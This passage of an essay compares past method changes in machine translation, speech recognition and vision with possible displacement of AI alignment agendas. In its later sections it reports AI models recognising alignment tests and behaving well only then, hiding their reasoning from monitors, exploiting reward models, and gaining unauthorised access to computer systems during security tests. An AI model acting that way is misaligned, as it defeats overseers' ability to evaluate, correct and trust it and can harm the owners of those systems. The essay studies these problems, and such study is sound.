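Supporters of hand-written rules could make the same defence by saying they only needed more rules. A better sign of a progressive programme is success on problems it was not designed for. IBM's formula worked for speech and then for translation, and convolutional networks worked on digits and then on photographs. The Montreal group's methods worked on weather forecasts but failed on aviation manuals. This test is much easier to apply in hindsight, though, since few people in 2010 could have known that the networks'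 results on photographs were about to improve so much.

Both accounts apply only by analogy. Dotan and Milli note that a type of model, such as a neural network, is not a theory and contains no claims about the world that an experiment could refute.

### What Weaver proposed in 1949

The case for continuity starts with Warren Weaver's memorandum *Translation* (1949), which reproduces a letter he had sent to the mathematician Norbert Wiener two years earlier. In it he suggested treating a Russian article as English "coded in some strange symbols", which is almost exactly how IBM later treated French. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for this to be very hopeful.

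Weaver also suggested using nearby words to choose between the meanings of a word. Someone who sees only the word "fast" cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". The meaning becomes clear if the reader can also see enough words, N, on either side. Weaver wanted researchers to find out how large N must be for different kinds of text. He ruled out a dictionary of all possible phrases because there would be too many. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and two words on either side, for example, there are 2,000⁵ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁶. Phrase-based systems later avoided this problem by storing only phrases that occurred in their training text.

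Weaver thought perfect translation was "almost surely unattainable" but that a program could keep its errors below a stated percentage, and he called for statistical studies of meaning as a first step. He did not describe how a program could learn translations from parallel text, which was the core of IBM's work, though his proposals sound like the methods of the 1990s. He thought the most promising route was to translate through an "as yet undiscovered universal language", which he compared to a basement shared by separate towers from which speakers of different languages shout to each other. That route is closer to the interlingual systems that disappointed their developers in the 1960s.

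Part of Weaver's evidence was also weak. He had heard of a mathematician who deciphered a coded Turkish message without knowing Turkish, and he took this as a sign that all languages share statistical properties. Hutchins explains that English letter frequencies happened to match those of Turkish once the sender had replaced the special Turkish letters.

The limits of computers explain why Weaver's idea came too early better than Kuhn's account of such ideas does. The computers of 1949 could not have run IBM's models, and Lee adds that early experiments with machine learning gave poor results. Kuhn's example is Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the Sun. Astronomers had no reason to take him seriously because the existing astronomy was not in trouble. This fits Weaver less well because machine translation had no established method in 1949, whether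 in trouble or not.

Opposition to statistical methods then grew. In 1969, Noam Chomsky called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion. Ney (2012), who worked on statistical translation himself, quotes this in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* and recalls that most experts on language processing and artificial intelligence agreed.

### Newcomers at IBM

Jelinek (2009) writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that only four of the early members of IBM's speech group knew anything about speech. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their doctoral theses on information theory, and Robert Mercer was a physicist who joined after the IBM group he was meant to work in had closed. IBM started the speech group in 1972 partly because it worried that customers would stop needing faster computers, and speech recognition seemed likely to use a lot of computing.

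IBM also lent the group three linguists. One of them, Stan Petrick, offered to "just make a little grammar" for the language model but never did. All three went back to their old department.

Jelinek was interested in linguistics, despite his joke about firing linguists. As a student at MIT he sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his thesis first. He then chose a job at Cornell because the linguist Charles Hockett, later a member of ALPAC, wanted to apply information theory to language with him. By the time Jelinek arrived, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas. In the 1980s the IBM group was still "sure" that grammar would improve its language model, and in 1987 it paid Lancaster University to mark the grammatical structure of many sentences.

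Jelinek's account is not neutral, however. He calls Dragon clearly the best speech recogniser in ARPA's 1970s programme, although it was not among the four systems in the final tests, which Harpy won.

### What the sceptics objected to

The clearest evidence of a rupture is the review that IBM's first translation paper received in March 1988. The anonymous reviewer wrote that Weaver's statistical approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken" by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The second objection would stand even if IBM's translations were good, because it concerns what kind of work belongs in the field, which is the sort of disagreement Kuhn had in mind. But the reviewer knew the idea and its history, so the method was out of favour rather than unfamiliar.

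Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the proceedings of the same conference include *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988). The reviewer therefore did not keep the work out for long, if at all.

The two sides then argued for years. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, conceded that IBM's approach had done better than many sceptics expected, but said it was less novel than its supporters suggested and had not equalled Systran. He was right on both points at the time. In 1996 Knoblock still described three camps. One thought good translation needed large knowledge bases, another thought building them was impractical, and a third was trying to combine the approaches. Another group, which had started a few years before IBM, translated by adapting stored examples.

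Some researchers switched from the old methods to the new ones. Eugene Charniak, a founder of the computer science department at Brown, wrote a textbook on statistical language learning in 1993. When he received a lifetime award in 2011, he said that he and many others had been on a "false track" in thinking that the mathematics of language processing was logic (Brown University, 2011).

Movement in the other direction was rarer, but *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Magerman, 1994) gives an example. David Magerman worked with IBM's group on a program that finds the grammatical structure of sentences, and he hoped to prove that this needed no linguists. On 1,473 test sentences, his program scored 78 percent on a lenient measure, compared with 69 percent for a grammar that an expert had refined for most of a decade. But only about 35 percent of the program's analyses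 were completely right. Magerman concluded that linguists were no longer needed to write rules but were still crucial for telling the program which clues to consider, though later networks learned the clues as well.

In computer vision, Jitendra Malik has recalled that he doubted neural networks and told Geoffrey Hinton before 2012 that they would convince vision researchers only if they did well on the field's own photographs. Malik likes to think that this advice helped inspire AlexNet. A joke of the time held that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Yet Malik had said in advance what evidence would change his mind, and it did, so there was an agreed test of the kind that Kuhn's incommensurable paradigms are supposed to lack.

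### Topics that rose and topics that people abandoned

People tend to remember dramatic moments, so counts of published papers are a useful check on their recollections. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning analysed about 12,500 papers on language processing. They used the same archive as Anderson and colleagues' later study of careers, and likewise had a program sort words into topics. The probabilistic topic, for instance, included "model", "probability", "data" and "corpus". A topic's strength in a year is its average share of the words in each of that year's papers. If a topic made up 60, 30 and 0 percent of the words in a year's three papers, its strength that year would be 30 percent.

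Probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Hall and his co-authors looked at the ten papers from that year that scored highest on probabilistic models and a related topic, classification. Six of them, including IBM's translation paper, either dealt with speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition. This supports the view that statistical methods entered language processing through speech research, although ten papers from one year are a small sample. Only one of the ten appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, while five appeared at COLING, whose reviewer had been so hostile to IBM.

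The topics that lost most ground were the formal study of meaning, programs for understanding stories, and models of dialogue based on the speakers' plans. Overall, research on meaning fell steeply between 1978 and 2001 and may have recovered afterwards. Statistical methods may have sped up this decline, but they can't have started it, because it began about ten years before they rose. Part of the early fall may also come from the archive, which includes a workshop series on theoretical issues that ended in 1987.

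Hall and colleagues borrowed from Kuhn the idea that a change in vocabulary indicates a change in thinking, though they noted that he meant much larger shifts. Relying on vocabulary can exaggerate how sharp a break was. A researcher who used to write about choosing the right meaning of "pen" with rules, and now writes about choosing it with probabilities, will seem to have changed topics more than they have.

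### What happened to researchers who stayed with their topics

A field can also change because newcomers outnumber the people already there. The number of authors publishing in the association's conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, so even if everyone from 1980 had kept their old methods, they would now account for a tiny share of the work.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed 5,359 established researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. It tracked their papers at these conferences from 2003 to 2022. For each year, a program compared the text of a researcher's new papers with that of their earlier ones and gave a persistence score from 0 to 100, which averaged about 41. The study measured impact as the average citation rank of a researcher's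 papers that year, where 100 means the most cited at that conference that year.

Before 2013, persistence made no clear difference to impact. Afterwards, each additional point of persistence was associated with a drop of about 0.16 to 0.20 points in citation rank, depending on the version of the model. If one of two otherwise similar researchers scored ten points higher on persistence, that researcher's work would typically rank about two places lower in a list of 100 papers. The more persistent researcher would also publish about 0.28 more papers a year, or roughly one more every three and a half years.

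Persistence has little effect on impact. Persistence and its change after 2013 explain 0.4 percent of the variation in citation rank, and adding all the information about past success and collaborators raises this to only about 3 percent. When Bao and colleagues instead matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones ranked about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

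The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached 0.28 points per point of persistence by 2022. Entries to the ImageNet competition had changed almost completely by 2014, so the wider field was slower to change what it rewarded. Researchers who published a lot and those in long-standing teams moved away from their earlier work less than others did, and they also had the most output to lose by moving.

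These results do not show how people who stuck with the old methods fared, because someone who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and carried on would also get a high persistence score. Citations also partly reflect how popular a topic is, which accounted for about a fifth of the penalty. The number of researchers in the study with papers to compare fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the study selected people who had published by 2012, and many authors publish at such conferences only once or twice. Those who left tended to be less productive than those who stayed, but were not clearly more or less persistent.

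### Following the crowd

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language processing researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Many described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, people apply its method to every task they can find. When the easy results run out, they study the method's flaws until someone finds a new method. Interviewees often called these changes "paradigm shifts", but Kuhn meant much longer and deeper changes by that term.

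Some thought the latest cycles had gone too far. One said that when a technique shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned", and another that anyone who tries to break the paradigm gets bad reviews, which are "fatal these days". Citations support the first complaint. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the field's archive cited BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 percent in a single year. Shared software adds to this concentration by making the popular method much easier to use than the alternatives. Changes of method are therefore probably more abrupt than in the 1990s, when rule-based and statistical translation coexisted for years.

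Most of the 26 researchers interviewed worked at Western institutions, and all had been successful enough to stay in the field. Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their sample. The people who know most about abandoned topics may have left the field when those topics were dropped.

Dotan and Milli argue that a takeover also changes what counts as progress in the field. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group won four vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but these wins had far less effect than AlexNet's. When ImageNet's builders presented the dataset in 2009, critics asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs could not recognise one object well. After 2012, researchers took it for granted that tests should involve huge datasets and plenty of computing power, which suit neural networks. Dotan and Milli point out that these conditions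 favour rich companies, encourage the collection of personal data and require a lot of energy, so choosing them is partly a political decision.

They are right that accuracy alone ignores these costs. But the 2012 result did not come from a change in standards. Teams using hand-designed features had entered the same competition in 2010 and 2011, with the same scoring and the same number of training photographs. Neural networks soon also won on PASCAL, a test that the older community had built for its own methods.

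### How far "outside" is accurate

Lakatos's account fits most of this history better than Kuhn's. Rival programmes coexisted in speech and translation for a decade or more, and neural networks had a minority of supporters throughout. Vision changed fast enough to look like one of Kuhn's revolutions, but there was no obvious crisis beforehand, as his account requires. Designed features were still reducing the error rate in the year before AlexNet, and most vision researchers expected further progress. Kuhn is more convincing on how people reacted, especially on why translation researchers kept working with rules for two decades after ALPAC, when they had no usable alternative.

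How far the methods came from outside differs from case to case.

| Change | Source of the idea | People who made it work |
|---|---|---|
| Speech: hidden Markov models | Statisticians at a defence institute, and information theory | A student at a leading speech laboratory, and IBM's newcomers |
| Speech: neural networks | Hybrid systems that speech researchers built around 1990 | Speech laboratories, with neural network researchers from Toronto |
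| Translation: statistics | Speech recognition, and in part Weaver's memorandum | IBM's speech group |
| Translation: neural networks | Neural network research, including a proposal from 1997 | Neural network researchers, then established translation groups |
| Vision: convolutional networks | Networks for reading digits | Neural network researchers, using a dataset built by vision researchers |

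Statistical translation is the clearest case of a method from outside, even though Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach to translation in 1949. The IBM researchers who developed it came from speech recognition, and several took a crash course in French only after they had started.

In speech recognition, a mixture of insiders and newcomers made hidden Markov models work, and the later change to neural networks came largely from within the field.

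Convolutional networks came from outside only in a social sense. Most vision researchers already knew about the method and had considered and dismissed it.

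## Whether AI alignment research could be displaced in the same way

Most alignment research already trains or studies neural networks, so a switch from hand-written rules to learning is unlikely to displace it. But statistical translation and the Gaussian mixture models used in speech recognition also learned from data, and neural networks replaced them. An alignment agenda would be displaced in the same way if people eventually made advanced AI safe with a method that used few of the agenda's results.

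### Four agendas in outline

Companies train their chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score s that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. If they choose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that get high scores.

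Interpretability researchers study a network's internal numbers to try to work out what it is computing. They hope to learn, for example, whether a model is pursuing a goal that its answers do not reveal.

Research on scalable oversight asks how people, or weaker models, can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. One proposal is debate. Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, too many for the judge to add up. Each model states a total for the first 500 and the last 500, and they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half the same way, and after about ten rounds the judge only has to check one number.

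Some researchers instead develop a mathematical theory of agents. They define an ideal reasoner or decision-maker and prove what it would do. AIXI, a well-known ideal, needs unlimited computing power, so some of this work concerns agents that have limited resources and are part of the world they reason about.

### Whether a new paradigm is coming

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that a field usually has one central problem, and that if the current paradigm cannot solve it, small advances within that paradigm will probably be useless to the paradigm that does. He is certain that alignment will change paradigms before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

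A critic replied that many fields have no such problem and advance through small improvements that combine well. In AI, one team can improve the training text while another improves the network's design, and the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapping gains, which only partly support this. Wentworth answered that AI developers can work this way because their field has already solved its central problem.

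The two also disagree about timing. The critic expects new paradigms eventually, but perhaps only after AI systems have taken over alignment research from people. Wentworth considers that handover unsafe, because AI systems could produce research that looks right but fails on later, more powerful systems. People could catch the flaws only if they already understood what carries over from one kind of AI to the next. So the dispute is largely about whether people can judge alignment research they could not have done themselves.

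Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) avoids the question by assuming that current methods will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. This lets the company aim for an "anytime" approach, which it could put in place at any point. The paper considers two ways the assumption could fail, a stall in progress and a shift to a new paradigm. It presents evidence against a stall, arguing that current methods will keep improving in the near future. That evidence does little to rule out a paradigm shift, because hand-designed visual features were also still improving in the year before AlexNet. The stronger reason for the assumption is that nobody can run experiments on a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

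Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a "brain-like" kind of AI very different from large language models. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from today's models to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, when asked, that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as if they won't. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, brain-like AI would pursue its goals with no concern for human life. On his view, success in aligning language models is weak evidence that this future AI can be aligned.

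How much alignment work would survive depends on how new the new paradigm is. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats AI systems as branches of a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and training on human feedback in 2022. The essay uses the tree to argue that AI could become dangerous soon even if it needs a new paradigm. The same tree gives a rough idea of what alignment researchers could lose:

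| Where the new kind of AI branches off | Likely to survive | Likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|
| After the transformer | Most current work | Details of particular models |
| After deep learning, before the transformer | Human feedback, debate, methods for studying single neurons | Analysis of attention |
| Before neural networks | Theory of agents, and debate if the AI can argue in language | Nearly all interpretability |

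Replacing attention with something more efficient would be a change of the middle kind. Byrnes expects a larger one.

### Safety methods that improve with more computing

If cheaper computing favours general methods, as Sutton argues, alignment researchers could look for methods that benefit from it too. *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) proposes requiring that solutions to AI safety get better with more computing. For example, more rounds in a debate should make the judge more confident in the result. A model that reasons about written safety rules before it answers should follow them better if it reasons for longer.

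The essay adds that the ideal result such a method approaches as computing power grows has to be safe. Theorists would work out where a method leads with unlimited resources, while experimenters would check whether real systems come close to the theory's assumptions. For debate, theorists would have to show that honest arguments win when both sides play perfectly. One known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.

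A reader of the essay pointed out that training on human feedback also gets higher scores by using more computing. But if this training goes on long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, because the chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Larger reward models reduce this gap between score and quality.

The condition about the ideal result is therefore the important part of the proposal. It is also the hard part, because it requires knowing what a safe result would be. Even a method that improves with more computing can be displaced, as Google's tables of word sequences were.

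### Sparse autoencoders and what they were for

Interpretability is the best test case so far, because its leading groups have recently changed their approach. One of their main difficulties was that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

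A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It learns a large dictionary of "features" and rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

loss = (reconstruction error)² + 0.1 × (sum of the feature strengths)

where the second term favours short descriptions. Suppose a model has just read a contract in French and its internal state is (3, 4). The dictionary contains "French" = (1, 0), "contract" = (0, 1) and "French contract" = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3 × "French" + 4 × "contract" and 5 × "French contract" reproduce the state exactly. The first costs 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 and the second 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training prefers the combined feature. It does so even if the model itself handles language and document type separately. A low loss is therefore no guarantee that the features match the concepts the model uses.

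Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) regret measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Better designs improved these scores, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few features would handle unfamiliar text better than one trained directly on a model's internal numbers, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget selected knowledge. They did help researchers find things they were not looking for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a person. The team concluded that the method was useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

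When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, a more complex tool, did no better on this urgent problem.

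### From full explanation to monitoring

By December 2025 Nanda's team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to tasks with a measurable link to safety. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can no longer rely on reading it. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating.

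A newer tool translates a model's internal numbers into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes these numbers in words, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, but they became more informative as it went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

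In November 2026 the company Goodfire challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. The image network they studied had design faults that made its last layer hard to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training images, made at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B left only about 2 to 4 percent of cases unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

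These figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata admits that they depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. Also, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this objection by comparing neurons with random directions and testing whether a description predicts when a neuron responds. But outsiders do not know whether the results hold for companies' unpublished designs, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes.

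### Displacement or ordinary correction

So far this looks like ordinary correction. The same researchers changed their priorities after their own experiments, and they still use their earlier skills and many of their earlier tools. No outside method has done what they set out to do. The closest parallel is the move from words to phrases in statistical translation, which kept the data, the scores and most of the mathematics.

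Two developments could still turn it into displacement. First, if programs that describe internal numbers in words keep improving, they may make most manual analysis of networks unnecessary, much as training made hand-written rules for segmenting speech unnecessary. Second, if Cammarata is right, many of the feature dictionaries that researchers built for particular models will be of little further use. The replacement would then be an older approach from inside the field, the study of individual neurons, which researchers pursued before they turned to autoencoders. It would also show how hard it is to predict which research will last, since Nanda and colleagues had named superposition as a topic likely to stay relevant across different network designs, and within a year Cammarata was disputing its best-known example.

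Giving up on full explanation is weak evidence that nobody will achieve it. After the ALPAC report, many translation researchers also settled for useful but limited systems, and a different method later achieved much of the original goal. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue with it, but they think most researchers already lean too far toward it.

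### Safety scores that rise with capability

Speech researchers had word error rate and vision researchers had ImageNet, but alignment researchers have no measure that all of them accept. Also, a safety score can rise merely because models get better at everything.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They collected scores for 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into the single weighted score that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' order on this capability score with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation:

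ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four ranks differ by one, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. In the results below, higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
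| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical acts in text games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. The first three safety tests therefore measured much the same thing as tests of general ability. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on them as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. On the last test, more capable models did worse.

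Ren and colleagues also criticise research on scalable oversight, because two question sets it uses, GPQA and QuALITY, have correlations of 0.78 and 0.89. This criticism is less convincing, because a debate experiment can use hard questions to measure how much the debate helps a judge who does not know the answers, and that gain may have little to do with how well a model answers the questions alone.

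Newer studies give more mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 53 models and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often rank the models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. Models' main scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records they correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

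R-Judge's main score also has a simple flaw. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, the unsafe records that a model catches and the model's warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, it scores

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation was weaker in a larger group of models.

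Without an agreed score, a better alignment method is less likely to displace a worse one. Jitendra Malik could say in advance which test would change his mind about neural networks, but alignment researchers have no equivalent test. There is also a risk that ordinary progress in AI could solve an agenda's problem without it, if the agenda's score rises with capability. This may already be happening with models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions, but not with sycophancy, at least in the models Ren and colleagues tested. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that safety and capability in AI agents are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced the agents' weaknesses more than general improvement would predict.

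### Hidden and irreversible failures

Anyone who knows both languages can usually spot a bad translation, but alignment failures can be much harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 percent looked like success until researchers altered the model's internal state. An inadequate alignment method may therefore keep its reputation longer than an inadequate translation program would and be displaced more slowly.

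Some failures also cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The company blames its operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These failures came to light and helped to focus research, but a far more capable system might cause damage that leaves no chance to correct the method. Displacement would then be more damaging, because the old method's faults could become clear only after people had relied on it for something irreversible.

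### Too little time to switch

Translation researchers had no deadline. Almost 20 years passed between IBM's first paper on statistical translation and Google's decision to drop Systran, and in the meantime Systran's customers had a usable product. If AI systems become dangerous within a few years, a better alignment method that needs 20 years to mature will arrive too late to displace existing methods. Such a deadline would make displacement less likely to happen in time, and more harmful if it happened close to the deadline, because researchers would have little time to rebuild their tools.

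AI systems could bring new paradigms sooner by doing much of the research themselves. This is the main reason Wentworth's critic expects new paradigms. But faster research would also speed up the development of more capable AI, so it would help only if it improved alignment methods more than capabilities.

### A subject that keeps changing

French grammar, the human voice and the appearance of bicycles hardly changed between 1960 and 2020, so recordings and parallel text stayed useful after the methods built on them were replaced. AI systems, by contrast, change within months, and a feature dictionary built for one model does not work for the next. An alignment method can therefore fail because the models have changed, even if no better method exists.

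Reading a model's written reasoning, which has been one of the simplest ways to catch misbehaviour, is a current example. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. New designs can also help. For example, the changes that made deep image networks easier to train also made their neurons easier to interpret.

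On balance, because the systems that alignment research studies keep changing, displacement is more likely than it was in translation, speech or vision, and less of the earlier work would survive it. The theory of agents is the least exposed of the four agendas because it does not depend on how any particular system is built. For the same reason, its proofs concern idealised agents and may never apply to the systems that people actually build.

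## Choosing alignment research that may be superseded

The alignment agenda most likely to survive a change of method may achieve less than the others. Anyone choosing between agendas therefore has to weigh how much each would achieve against how much of its work would still be useful after such a change.

### A formula for two agendas

Let V be an agenda's value if its method is still in use when people need it, p the chance that another method has replaced it by then, and f the share of V that carries over to the new method. Then

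expected value = V × [(1 − p) + p × f]

Suppose agenda A studies the inner workings of one type of language model. It is worth 10 if that type stays in use (V = 10) and a tenth as much if the method changes (f = 0.1). Agenda B develops ways of testing any AI system and is worth 5 in either case. If p is the probability that the method changes, the expected value of A is 10 × [(1 − p) + 0.1p] = 10 − 9p, which equals the value of B when p = 5/9, or about 56 percent.

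If the chance of replacement is 15 percent a year, then p after t years is 1 − 0.85^t.

| Years until people need the work | p | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 39% | 6.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 56% | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 80% | 2.8 | 5 |

These figures are invented, but they show how strongly f affects the time A stays ahead. If A's researchers could raise its carry-over from 0.1 to 0.4, A would stay ahead for 11 years instead of five. At 0.5 or above, A would never fall behind. Making results easier to reuse may therefore be a better response to the risk of being superseded than switching agendas.

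The formula leaves out several things. V should be the value that one more researcher adds, which is usually smaller when many people already work on the agenda. The term f should also include any lessons from a failed agenda, such as those from Google DeepMind's disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders.

The work might also produce the new method. Speech laboratories, for example, built the hybrid recognisers that brought neural networks into speech recognition. If agenda A gives a 1 percent chance of finding a method worth 100, that chance adds 1 to its value, and the two agendas tie after almost seven years.

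### When to do which kind of work

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in the 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* that the best kind of work depends on how far away the danger is. People see distant problems less clearly, so someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that another risk mattered more, that they studied the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

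Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one. People who learn skills early can use them for more years, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, though Ord was unsure how much this matters. Early research on a specific problem can still be worthwhile if it shows which parts matter or persuades other scientists to take the problem seriously.

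Ord assumed, based on surveys of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the risk is much closer, the case for postponing specific research is weaker. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that we cannot determine from the evidence when AI will transform the world, and that people working on the problem should plan their combined efforts around this uncertainty.

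Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to do some specific research early even if AI is probably far off. If advanced AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its safety, so each person's work matters more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of an extra year of one person's research is inversely proportional to that total. If people would do 1,000 person-years of research before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year is worth ten times as much in the early case.

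The early case here means AI at roughly human level within 20 years, and the late case means 20 to 70 years. The value of work on the early case, divided by the value of work on the late case, is

(chance of early / chance of late) × (usefulness of today's work for early / for late) × (total work for late / for early)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early case is about three times as valuable as work on the late case. In a second model, work done now attracts more work later. This model replaces the last two factors with the ratio of past work on the two cases, for which the median estimate was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case clearly dominates and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for each.

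These numbers are weak evidence, since most of them come from only five people. Their most extreme answers would put the first result anywhere between 0.12 and 153. But the models are still useful for seeing how different estimates would change the result. If the other medians stay the same, both models favour the early case for anyone who thinks early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. Research for the early case is also less likely to be superseded, because there is less time for new methods to appear.

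### Which outputs are likely to last

An agenda produces several kinds of output, which can have very different values of f. Nobody has measured these values, so the ratings below are judgments based on the history of translation, speech and vision and on how quickly AI systems change.

| Output | Likely carry-over (judgment) | Main reason |
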